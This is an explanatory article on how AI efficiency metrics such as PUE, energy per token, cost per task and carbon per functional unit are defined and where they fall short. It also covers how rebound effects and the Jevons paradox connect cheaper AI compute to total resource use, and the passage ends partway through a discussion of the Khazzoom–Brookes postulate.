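# AI Efficiency Metrics, Rebound Effects and Whether a Workload Is Worth Running

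## What AI efficiency metrics measure and what they leave out

An AI efficiency metric is a ratio between a computing system's output and the electricity, water or money used, or the carbon emitted, to produce it. The output may be a single calculation, a piece of text, an answer or a finished task. Engineers use these ratios to tune hardware and software, companies quote them to customers, and much of the public argument about AI's environmental impact relies on them.

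A ratio of this kind does not measure whether the work should be done at all. A service that writes fraudulent emails and a service that drafts appointment letters for a hospital can run the same model on the same chips and use the same number of watt-hours per message. They differ in net social value, which is the benefit of the work over its best alternative, minus all its costs. Efficiency affects only the costs in that calculation.

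### Basic terms

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then produce text. They read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical book contains about 100,000 of them (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026, *The environmental impact of ICT*). Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as a reply to a question. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, running searches or code as it goes.

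Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers measure in operations or hours of chip time. Most AI compute takes place on accelerators, which are chips that carry out many operations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A workload is computing work that someone runs for a purpose, and it can range from one training run to a year of requests to a chatbot.

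A watt is a rate of energy use, a joule is the energy used in one second at one watt, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

### The total-use identity

Total use follows from a simple identity:

total resource use = resource per unit of output × number of units

An efficiency metric measures the resource used per unit of output, or the inverse, output per unit of resource. It doesn't include the number of units, which has to come from another source.

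By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion queries a day. At 0.3 Wh each, a negligible amount on a household's electricity bill, Rottenberg and colleagues calculate a total of 750 megawatt-hours a day. They compare this with an outside estimate of 7,200 megawatt-hours for training GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. At that rate, ten days of queries would use more electricity than the training did.

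The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Between 2015 and 2022, the number of workloads in the world's data centres rose from 180 million to 800 million, while electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced in the same paper. Energy per workload therefore fell by about 62 to 73 percent, while total energy rose by 20 to 70 percent. An operator could truthfully publish either number. The factors are also not independent, since a cheaper unit tends to attract more use. Economists call the share of the expected saving lost this way the rebound effect.

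### Power usage effectiveness

The usual metrics apply at three levels, which *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes as the building, the computing equipment inside it and the application that runs on the equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, belongs to the building:

PUE = total energy use of the data centre ÷ energy use of its computing equipment

*xPUE* (2025) expresses power usage effectiveness (PUE) as 1 plus the ratio of overhead energy to computing energy. Overhead includes cooling and power conversion. A building with no overhead would have a PUE of exactly 1.

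Data-centre operators are the main users of PUE, partly because they nearly always have the data. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an industry average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007 but almost flat for the last seven years. That average gives every site equal weight. When the Uptime Institute weighted sites by capacity in *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the average fell to 1.36, because large new data centres waste less energy.

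Power usage effectiveness (PUE) divides a data center's total energy use by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so it counts energy used by idle servers the same as energy used by busy ones. Suppose a site uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for overhead, which gives a PUE of 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. The operator then switches off idle servers that were using 20 units. Overhead drops only to 18, because some pumps and power equipment run regardless of load. PUE rises to 98 ÷ 80 = 1.225, even though total energy use has fallen from 120 units to 98.

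| | Computing | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 120 | 1.2 |
| After | 80 | 18 | 98 | 1.225 |

The site does the same useful work with 18 percent less energy, but its PUE worsens from 1.2 to 1.225. Conversely, an operator could lower its PUE from 1.225 to 1.2 by plugging in servers that have no work to do.

PUE also leaves out water use. Sites that evaporate water can use less electricity for cooling, and *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that on-site water use often goes with a lower PUE. Operators measure water separately with water usage effectiveness, which *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) gives as annual water use in cubic metres divided by the computing equipment's energy in megawatt-hours. This ratio has the same denominator as PUE, so it doesn't measure what the servers are doing either.

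The large operators already run at a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, so they have little room to improve it, while their computing load keeps growing. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) uses the term "metric substitution" for presenting a better ratio for one operation as proof that the whole system is becoming sustainable.

### Operations and tokens per joule

A machine's efficiency is usually measured as useful calculation per unit of energy, in operations per joule or, equivalently, operations per second per watt, since a watt is a joule per second. Supercomputer centres use this ratio to compare designs. TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, also publishes the Green500, which ranks the same machines by billions of operations per second per watt on a standard test, solving a very large set of linear equations.

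Machines with similar efficiency can differ greatly in size, as the June 2026 list shows. KAIROS, a machine in Toulouse, ranked first for efficiency at 73.28 billion operations per second per watt, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 60.94, or 17 percent less, and TOP500 ranks it second in the world for speed. Dividing each machine's speed by its efficiency gives a power draw of about 42 kilowatts for KAIROS and about 30 megawatts for El Capitan, some 700 times as much.

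The efficiency of language models is usually measured in tokens per joule or its inverse, energy per token. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 generative AI models, including some that make images or video, on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. To calculate energy per token, they waited until each server was handling as many requests at once as its settings allowed, then divided energy by tokens generated.

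Energy per token can hide large differences in energy per response, as one of the paper's comparisons shows. The model Qwen 3 32B can answer directly or can first "reason", writing out long intermediate steps. At its most efficient setting, it used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 when reasoning through problems, about twice as much. Per response, it used 95 joules and 2,192 joules, a 23-fold difference, because the reasoning answers were also much longer, averaging 7,035 tokens against 627. These measurements cover only the GPUs, which by the paper's estimate account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power.

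Energy per token also depends on how the operator runs the server. In some cases, handling more requests together cut it by a factor of three to five but slowed replies, and the ratio also leaves out response speed.

### Watt-hours per prompt

Energy per prompt, the figure that reaches newspapers, is the total energy used over a period divided by the number of prompts (user requests) in that period. The hard part is deciding what to count in the total.

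In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) count the energy used by accelerators, their supporting processors and memory, machines on standby, and the building's overhead. They exclude training, outside networks and users' devices. They estimate that a text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh, or 0.10 Wh if they count only active accelerators at the most efficient sites.

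Their figure is a median, chosen to describe a typical request because a small share of prompts, those with very long outputs or on underused models, consumes a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a sensible choice for a user who wonders how much energy one question uses, but it does not fit the identity, in which total energy is the mean energy per prompt times the number of prompts. When a few prompts use far more energy than the rest, the median lies below the mean, so multiplying it by the number of prompts gives a total that is too low.

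The other problem is that prompts vary in how much work they require. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to a common boundary that includes servers and building overhead but excludes standby machines and hardware manufacturing.

| Unit of work | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
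| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The chat figure is fairly solid, since five estimates for mainstream assistants, made by different methods, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The agent figures are the weakest in the database because they rest on two people's usage logs and a guess at the energy a model needs to re-read stored text, which no provider discloses. Even so, one line typed to a chatbot and one line typed to a coding agent each count as one prompt, though their energy use may differ by a factor of 440.

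Bahi also turns the identity into a rule of thumb. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor. A billion short chat answers a day need only about 14 megawatts. If a billion people each used twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, they would need about 63 gigawatts, close to the average draw projected for all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

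### Cost per token and cost per completed task

Model providers sell inference by the million tokens, and finance departments have also adopted the token as a unit. *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026), written for the FinOps Foundation, an organization for people who manage cloud spending, treats the token as the unit through which a company meters its AI use and connects it to business results. The foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* warns companies to count the cost of the surrounding infrastructure too.

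A token has several prices, however. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, reconstruct the bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, like this:

bill = input price × (new input + 1.25 × cache writes + 0.1 × cache reads) + output price × output

The cache stores text that the model has already processed. An agent re-sends its whole history at every step, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the part already in the cache.

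This makes the average cost per token misleading. Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and an agent stores 100,000 tokens of history. Writing them to the cache costs 12.5 cents, and each later read costs 1 cent. With one read, the agent has used 200,000 tokens for 13.5 cents, or 68 cents per million. With ten reads, it has used 1.1 million tokens for 22.5 cents, or 20 cents per million. The total bill is two thirds higher with ten reads, even though the cost per token is 70 percent lower.

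Counting tokens saved can mislead in the same way. Weinberger and Hozez ran a coding agent on identical tasks with and without tools that compress the command output it reads. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4 percent of the command-output tokens, but the total cost rose by 6.8 percent. Command and tool output made up only about 3.3 percent of the cost, so compressing it could save little. The agent also sometimes went looking for what the tool had deleted, and each extra step re-sent the whole history.

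Their preferred measure is cost per successful execution, which is the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs at $1 each yield five working results, each result costs $2. A cheaper set-up that costs 80 cents per run but succeeds only three times in ten costs $2.67 per result. A fair comparison needs many runs because token costs vary widely even between repeated attempts at the same task, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) documents.

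Cost per successful task is the common ratio closest to what a buyer cares about, but it has gaps. Someone has to define success, and a looser definition lowers the cost per task with no change in the system. The ratio also usually leaves out the time people spend setting the task and checking the result, and whether the task mattered. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied software engineers at JetBrains in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* and concluded that spending on tokens measures how much people use agents, not the value of what they make.

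### Carbon per functional unit

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body whose steering members include Google and Microsoft, maintains a formula for emissions that is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* defines it as

SCI = (O + M) per R

O is operational emissions, calculated as electricity use times the carbon intensity of the local grid. M is a share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware. If a server's manufacture emitted 1,000 kg of carbon and the server lasts four years, an hour of exclusive use adds about 29 g to M. R is the functional unit, chosen to match how the software scales, such as a user, a transaction, a request or a training run. Buying carbon offsets or renewable certificates does not lower the score.

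SCI covers more than the other ratios because it includes hardware manufacture and the energy used by reserved but idle machines. The specification describes the result as "a score rather than a total", so a company whose emissions rise by half while its users double will report a per-user score one quarter lower.

The score then depends heavily on R, the functional unit. The Green Software Foundation ratified a version of the SCI for AI in the last quarter of 2025, according to the timeline in *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*. This version accepts tokens, inferences or operations as units and, as the Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* explains, calls for one score for developing a model and another for using it. But an agent that needs three attempts at a job can have the same carbon per token as one that succeeds on the first. In the Foundation's *Beyond Watts*,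 the executive director therefore proposes the completed task, at an agreed level of quality, as the unit for agents. *Beyond Watts* also concedes that value "should not justify unlimited consumption" and that absolute reductions still matter.

### Accuracy per watt

Some researchers put correct answers into the ratio directly. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, wanted to know whether small models on laptops and desktop machines could take over work from large models in data centres. They tested more than 20 small models on a million real queries and defined four measures, two of which rest on accuracy:

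accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

Unlike accuracy per joule, accuracy per watt does not account for how long a chip takes to answer. A chip that draws half the power and takes twice as long uses the same energy per answer, but its accuracy per watt doubles. Between 2023 and 2025, the best local combinations of model and chip improved 5.3-fold in accuracy per watt and 18-fold in accuracy per joule. The second gain was larger because the newer chips were faster.

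"Intelligence" here means a score of 1 or 0 on each query. On test questions, the small model scores 1 if its answer matches the key. On open-ended chat, it scores 1 if another model judges its reply to be at least as good as a larger model's. Correct answers count the same whether the question is trivial or hard, and a harmful mistake lowers the score no more than a harmless one. Power is measured only for the accelerator, with one query at a time, so the metric also leaves out the power used by the rest of the computer.

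### Uses of the ratios

Efficiency metrics are most useful when the systems being compared produce the same output. Chung and colleagues ran the same language models on an older and a newer Nvidia chip under the same limits on response time. The newer chip used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent. If someone is going to run the model at that speed anyway, the efficiency ratio is enough to choose the chip.

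Efficiency metrics are also good at exposing waste. Once operators could track PUE, they found cheap fixes such as supplying warmer air, putting barriers between hot and cold aisles, and improving controls, which lowered average PUE from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014. Donnellan and colleagues recommend using PUE to follow one site over time, but advise against using it to compare a few dissimilar sites because climate and backup requirements affect it considerably.

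Planners of new capacity also need the ratios because electricity supply often limits what they can build. At 0.312 joules per token, a megawatt of GPU power yields about 3.2 million tokens a second for a reasoning model like Qwen 3 32B, and about 6.6 million at the conversational rate. Multiplying expected requests per second by energy per request gives the power a site must secure. This calculation depends on a forecast of demand, and doubling tokens per joule reduces the power needed only if the number of tokens less than doubles.

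## How a fall in unit cost changes total use

Doubling the tokens a chip produces per joule halves the electricity needed for the same work, but it also makes the work cheaper, which increases demand. Whether total electricity use rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Economists measure buyers' response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. Demand is elastic when this elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

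Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, illustrate the rebound effect with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. An engineer would expect a more efficient model to save 10 kilowatt-hours. If cheaper cooling leads to 1 kilowatt-hour of extra use, the rebound is 10 percent. A rebound of 100 percent cancels the saving. Economists call a larger rebound backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal use.

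### The rebound formula

Let e be the resource used per unit of output, s the share of the unit price that pays for the resource, and ε the price elasticity of demand. Suppose e falls by a small percentage, x.

1. The resource accounts for a share s of the price, so the price falls by s × x percent.
2. Buyers respond by raising the quantity they buy by ε × s × x percent.
3. Total resource use is e times the quantity, and for small changes the two percentages add. The total therefore changes by −x + sεx, which gives:

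change in total resource use = −x × (1 − sε)

If the expected saving is x, increased demand cancels sεx of it, so the rebound is sε, where s is the resource's share of the price and ε is the elasticity of demand. Backfire, a rise in total use, occurs when sε is above 1, which means the elasticity is above 1/s. If a resource makes up half the price, using it more efficiently raises its total use only when the elasticity is above 2.

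*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists elastic demand as a condition for a direct rebound. That is too strict, because some rebound occurs whenever buyers respond to a lower cost by buying more. Elastic demand is the condition for backfire, and only when the resource makes up the entire cost.

A model of cryptocurrency mining shows how much s matters. Bitcoin miners compete for a reward by running calculations that do nothing except secure the currency. Some computer scientists want miners to run useful calculations instead, such as the matrix multiplications behind AI, and expect this to eliminate most of the wasted electricity. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, point out that the mining reward would then subsidize useful calculation, lowering its price and increasing its use.

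In Hull and Sattath's worked example, useful calculation uses 1 unit of electricity and mining uses another 0.25. Demand for useful calculation has an elasticity of 3 at the starting price. After the switch, its price falls by a sixth and its quantity rises by half, so total electricity use rises 20 percent, from 1.25 units to 1.5. This assumes that electricity is the only cost. Hull and Sattath also consider a case in which electricity is 80 percent of the cost of mining but only 40 percent of the cost of useful calculation. With the other numbers unchanged, the switch then has no effect on total electricity use.

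### Electricity savings and chip-time savings

For AI, s is small when the resource is electricity. The research group Epoch AI has modelled the annual cost of a typical US data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. The inputs include a PUE of 1.14, equipment running at 71 percent of capacity on average, and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. With these inputs, the data centre uses about 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $590 million. The total annual cost is $8.5 billion, most of it for servers and buildings, so electricity accounts for about 7 percent.

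Electricity's share of the annual cost depends on how long the chips last. If they last three years, the annual cost is about $13 billion and electricity is 4.5 percent of it. If they last seven years, the cost is $7 billion and electricity is 8.4 percent. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a similar figure, about 7 percent, but for the cost of power generation relative to the cost of a data centre. The price a customer pays also has to cover staff, research and profit, so electricity's share of that price is probably lower.

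When electricity makes up 7 percent of the price, an energy saving alone would backfire only if the elasticity were above 14. With a more plausible elasticity of 1.5, the rebound is about 10 percent. For example, suppose a cooling system or chip setting cuts electricity per token by 10 percent and changes nothing else. The price would fall by 0.7 percent, the number of tokens would rise by about 1 percent, and total electricity use would fall by about 9 percent.

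A gain in chip time lowers nearly every part of the cost per token. Suppose a software change lets every chip produce twice as many tokens per hour at the same power draw. The cost of the servers, building, network and electricity is then spread over twice as many tokens, which halves the electricity per token and nearly all of the cost per token. Electricity is still only 7 percent of the cost, but the price has fallen as fast as the electricity per token, which is equivalent to s = 1. An elasticity just above 1 is then enough to raise both total compute and total electricity use.

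When one improvement saves several things at once, the formula should therefore replace s with the percentage fall in price divided by the percentage fall in the resource used per unit.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, note that efficient equipment often costs more to buy, which discourages some of the extra use. In Britain, for example, an efficient condensing boiler cost £200 to £300 more than a conventional one. They single out computing as an area where better energy efficiency has long come with lower capital costs. Rebound estimates from boilers or cars may therefore be too low for chips.

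According to S&P Global, Nvidia claims that its new Vera Rubin platform has ten times the performance per watt of its current Blackwell generation, and the cost of a token could also fall tenfold. Each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about double the power of a Blackwell chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year on average. The effect on total electricity use depends heavily on how much the price of computing falls as efficiency improves.

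### A tenfold cost cut

The formula holds for small changes, but AI prices have fallen by large factors. A common simplification for large changes is to assume the same elasticity at every price. Quantity is then proportional to price raised to the power −ε, so a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 10 to the power ε. If the cut comes from a tenfold fall in compute per token and s is 1, it multiplies total compute by 10 to the power ε − 1.

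| Elasticity | Tokens | Total compute | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 59% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times | 129% |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times | 3.16 times | 340% |

At an elasticity of 0.8, the engineer expects compute to fall by 90 percent, but it falls by 37 percent, so 59 percent of the expected saving is lost. The small-change formula gives a loss of 80 percent. The size of the rebound after a large cut therefore depends on the method, though backfire begins at the same elasticity under both.

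A small difference in elasticity can change whether total compute rises or falls. At an elasticity of 0.8, compute falls by 37 percent, while at 1.1 it rises by 26 percent. Hull and Sattath cite estimates for cloud computing from about 0.5 to 1.2, a range that allows either outcome.

A tenfold cut in electricity per token would raise token use far less if it saved no chip time. With electricity at 7 percent of the price, the price would fall by 6.3 percent. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, token use would rise by only about 10 percent, and total electricity use would fall by 89 percent.

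Chip use can also fall while electricity use rises. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin delivers ten times the performance per watt at twice the power, or about twenty times the output per chip. If the price of a token fell tenfold and the elasticity were 1.1, customers would buy 12.6 times as many tokens. Serving them would take about 37% fewer chips and 26% more electricity.

Constant elasticity over a tenfold range of prices is a strong assumption. Gillingham and colleagues warn that any estimate comes from a particular time and place, and that demand is probably more elastic in the long run, when people have time to change their equipment and habits. An elasticity measured in the months after a price cut could miss most of the new products that the lower price makes possible. It could also reflect a burst of experimentation that fades.

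### More tokens, more spending, more compute

People who invoke Jevons in discussions of AI may mean that cheaper tokens increase token use, spending on AI, or compute and electricity use. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

After a price cut, the number of tokens rises if demand responds at all. Spending rises only if the elasticity, ε, is above 1, because the extra quantity must outweigh the lower price. Total resource use rises only if sε is above 1. When compute is the whole cost and sellers pass on every saving, spending and compute change by the same factor, which is probably why people often confuse them. Without those assumptions, tokens, spending or resource use can each rise without the other two.

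| Case | Tokens | Spending | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token and price both fall tenfold; elasticity 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 0.63 times |
| A seller raises its price by 20 percent; elasticity 0.5 | 0.91 times | 1.10 times | 0.91 times |
| A provider moves subscribers to a model that needs three times the compute per token; subscription fee and use stay the same | unchanged | unchanged | 3 times |

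The last case involves no price cut. A chart of total compute would still show a steep rise, which a reader could easily mistake for a response to cheaper tokens.

Computing can also grow without a matching rise in electricity use. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* reports that power demand from US data centres grew by 24 percent between 2005 and 2010, then levelled off until 2015 at under 2 percent of national electricity use, largely because computing and cooling became more efficient. Worldwide figures from Rottenberg and colleagues show that data centre electricity use still grew from 2015 to 2022, but much more slowly than workloads.

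The figures for that second period do not establish a rebound of more than 100 percent. Many of those workloads would have arrived anyway, as more people came online and companies moved their records into data centres. Gillingham and colleagues count only the growth caused by the efficiency gain as rebound. Measuring it requires an estimate of how much computing people would have bought at the old price, and neither of these totals provides one.

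### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The formula covers only the direct rebound, which is extra use of the service that became cheaper. *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications* (Borenstein, 2013) gives two reasons for energy use to rise after an efficiency gain. The energy-intensive good costs less to use, and the savings leave people wealthier. The increase in wealth affects energy use well beyond the original product.

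*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies the standard categories of rebound to AI. As examples of direct rebound, the paper cites chips and data centres, which have become more efficient while their total energy use has risen. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before. This growth is weak evidence of a direct rebound, because an investment boom or a leap in what models can do would also increase GPU sales.

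Direct rebound can take several forms. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell split the demand for an energy service into the number of devices, their size and how much people use them. In AI, cheaper computing may bring in new users, or lead existing users to choose larger models or leave agents running for longer. A survey that counts only users would miss the other two effects.

Indirect rebound is extra use of something else. For example, a driver who saves money on fuel may spend it on a flight. For AI, Luccioni and colleagues give the examples of speakers, refrigerators and other household devices that now come with AI functions, and phones that people replace because the old ones cannot run a new AI feature. These fit the usual definition only loosely, because someone who buys a new phone is not spending money saved on AI. People need the phone to use AI, so demand for it rises when AI becomes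 cheaper or better.

The size of the indirect effect depends on what people do with the savings. The data centre in Epoch AI's model uses about 0.8 kilowatt-hours per dollar of annual cost. If a company saves a dollar on computing and spends it on something that takes less energy per dollar to produce, the indirect effect lowers total energy use. If the dollar goes on air travel, the indirect effect could easily raise it.

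Economy-wide rebound works through prices and growth across many industries. When some buyers need less of a resource, its price may fall and other buyers may use more of it. Cheaper computing could also make whole industries more productive, and a larger economy uses more energy. Luccioni and colleagues point to technology companies' long-term contracts to buy renewable electricity. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed almost 30 percent of all such corporate contracts in 2020, and these contracts help finance wind and solar plants that also supply other customers. In this case, the economy-wide effect may reduce emissions even though the companies' own electricity use is growing.

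Some of the effects that they describe have little to do with the price of computing:

- AI can induce consumption of other goods. Amazon's recommendation system generates almost a third of the company's annual sales, and some of those purchases would not otherwise have happened.
- AI can free up time, which people may spend on something that uses more or less energy. A Google study found that route suggestions in Google Maps cut emissions by 3.4 percent on average, while early work on household and workplace automation pointed to higher resource use overall.
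- AI can change where resources are used. Phones lost about half their mass over a decade while the average data centre doubled in size, so some of the computing that people do on a small device takes place in a very large building elsewhere.

Nobody has a reliable total for all of these, and Luccioni and colleagues do not offer one. They accept the criticism that the Jevons paradox reduces a complicated set of causes to a single link between efficiency and consumption. Their categories are most useful as a list of places to look for rebound effects. Adding up separate estimates for each would be risky because, as Gillingham and colleagues observe, the categories overlap and the total is likely to be smaller than the sum of the estimates.

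### What weakens the chain

Between a better ratio and a larger total there are several steps, and each can fail.

**Incomplete pass-through.** A seller doesn't have to lower its price when its costs fall. If it passes on only a fraction k of the saving, the rebound becomes k × s × ε. With s equal to 1 and half the saving passed on, backfire needs an elasticity above 2. Flat subscriptions further weaken the link between cost and use, because subscribers pay the same whatever a token costs the provider. They benefit from a saving only if the provider raises their usage limits or gives them a better model.

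Hull and Sattath describe a case in which a mining reward for useful calculation does not lower the price buyers pay. Proving that a useful calculation took place requires some extra computing. If the reward is too small to pay for this overhead across the whole market, only some producers supply the proofs, and they spend the entire reward on the overhead. Buyers therefore have no reason to buy more, and electricity use stays the same.

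An AI company that keeps the savings from a lower unit cost may spend them on training larger models, which increases its compute use regardless of its customers' price elasticity.

**Limited capacity.** Suppose every available chip is busy and customers are waiting. If a software change halves the chip time per token, the number of tokens doubles and total compute stays at the limit. The rebound is exactly 100 percent whatever the elasticity, so while the shortage lasts, the change neither saves compute nor causes backfire. The shortage also keeps prices up. The cost per token falls by 50 percent, but at an elasticity of 1.5 the price has to fall by only 37 percent for customers to buy twice as many tokens, and the provider keeps the difference.

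This is close to the situation in 2026. Gartner (2026) describes AI capacity as constrained and forecasts that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 447 in 2025. Data centres need memory, networking and power as well as chips, and according to a Stanford course page, usable compute grows only as fast as the slowest of these. The page gives growth rates of 45 percent a year for chip production and 15 percent for energy capacity. Where power is the limit, a gain in tokens per joule has a larger effect than power's 7 percent share of cost would suggest, because it lets an operator serve more customers from the same grid connection. Over several years, high margins also give companies a reason to build more capacity.

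**Saturated demand.** People stop wanting more of most things at some point. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give the example of home heating, where the rebound should shrink quickly once rooms are warmer than about 22°C. They add that poorer households tend to have larger rebounds because they start further from having enough.

The demand curve in Hull and Sattath's example has such a limit, so a modest improvement in efficiency raises total compute and a very large one lowers it. Buyers take 1 unit at the starting price of 1 and would take 4 if the price were zero. The elasticity at the starting price is 3. If compute per unit and price fall together, total compute is up by a third when the price has fallen by a third. It then declines, returning to its original level when the price has fallen by two thirds. After a tenfold price cut, it is only 0.37 times the original amount, whereas a constant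 elasticity of 3 would have predicted a hundredfold increase.

Researchers disagree about whether demand for AI has a limit of this kind. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that reasoning models have none, because more compute keeps giving better answers. New uses can also increase demand at every price, so a limit that held for chatbots may not hold for agents.

Tokens are often a small part of the cost of using AI, because someone has to set the task, read the result and correct it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes this argument about machine evaluation, the use of AI to judge the quality of work. Cheaper evaluation may not lead to much more of it if an organisation has little it wants to evaluate, or if reviewing the results and fitting them into its work costs much more than running the model.

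Suppose a task takes $1 of tokens and $9 of a person's time. If an efficiency gain cuts both the compute per token and the token price tenfold, the full cost of the task falls from $10 to $9.10. If demand for the task has an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to its full cost, the number of tasks rises by only 15 percent, and total compute falls by 88 percent. An analyst who looked only at token prices would conclude that demand was very inelastic. But this result depends on the person's time staying at $9. If agents also became reliable enough to cut that to $0.90, the full cost would fall to $1, the number of tasks would rise 31.6-fold, and total compute would more than triple.

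## What the energy record shows about rebound effects

Economists have long records for coal, petrol, household electricity and light, but nobody has decades of data on how people respond to cheaper AI tokens. Where economists have measured rebound well, it usually offsets a modest part of the expected saving. Estimates for whole economies are much higher, some around 100 percent, but they rest on weaker evidence.

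### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons rejected the common reassurance that better engines and furnaces would make Britain's cheap coal last. He thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

Jevons starts from an identity much like the one for total computing, in which an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. Suppose blast furnaces begin to need less coal per ton of iron. Profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it, until the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons allowed that this might not happen in every industry, but argued that growth in one trade would still stimulate others, which would burn more coal too.

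Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Engineers rated later engines by how many pounds of water they could raise one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The average was 5.6 million pounds in 1769. James Watt's improved engine reached 21.6 million in 1776, and Cornish engines averaged 43 million in 1830. In his first edition, Jevons put the whole gain at ten- or fifteen-fold. In the second, he claims only "at least ten-fold", and there is a query beside the 1859 figures, which may refer to 112 pounds of coal instead of 84.

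Each improvement to the steam engine made steam worth using for something new. Jevons wrote that a better engine would greatly expand steam ploughing, the pumping of sewage from towns to farmland, and ocean shipping.

Jevons's best numbers come from the Scottish iron industry. Ironmasters had believed that furnaces needed a cold blast of air. When they switched to a hot one, coal use per ton of iron fell from seven tons to between two and two and a half.

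| Year | Iron made (tons) | Coal per ton of iron | Coal used in smelting (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 37,500 | 7 | 262,500 |
| 1863 | 1,160,000 | 2 | 2,320,000 |

Jevons called this a tenfold increase. His own figures give 8.8, or 11 if the furnaces used two and a half tons.

The table doesn't show that the hot blast caused the increase. At the old rate of seven tons of coal per ton of iron, 2.32 million tons of coal would have smelted about 331,000 tons of iron. So the hot blast raised coal use in smelting only if Scottish iron output in 1863 would otherwise have been below that amount, which is about nine times the 1830 output. That is plausible, but railways and machinery were raising demand for iron anyway, and Jevons didn't estimate what would have happened without the hot blast. John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's coal argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according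 to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001).

Jevons also made an exception for households. They burned about a third of Britain's coal, roughly a ton per person a year, mostly in open grates that wasted at least four fifths of the heat. He thought that if families could be persuaded to burn less, most of the coal saved would stay in the ground for later generations. Most of the good modern evidence on rebound comes from households and private cars, which are closer to this exception than to the furnaces he wrote about.

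### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the idea that better energy efficiency could increase energy use. Saunders (1992) named the claim after them in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth* and asked whether standard growth theory allows it.

In that theory, an economy produces one general good from capital, labour and energy. The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. A simplified version of the reasoning, with energy available at a fixed price, runs as follows:

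1. A 1 percent gain in energy efficiency makes heat and motion about 1 percent cheaper.
2. Firms respond by using about σ percent more heat and motion per unit of output.
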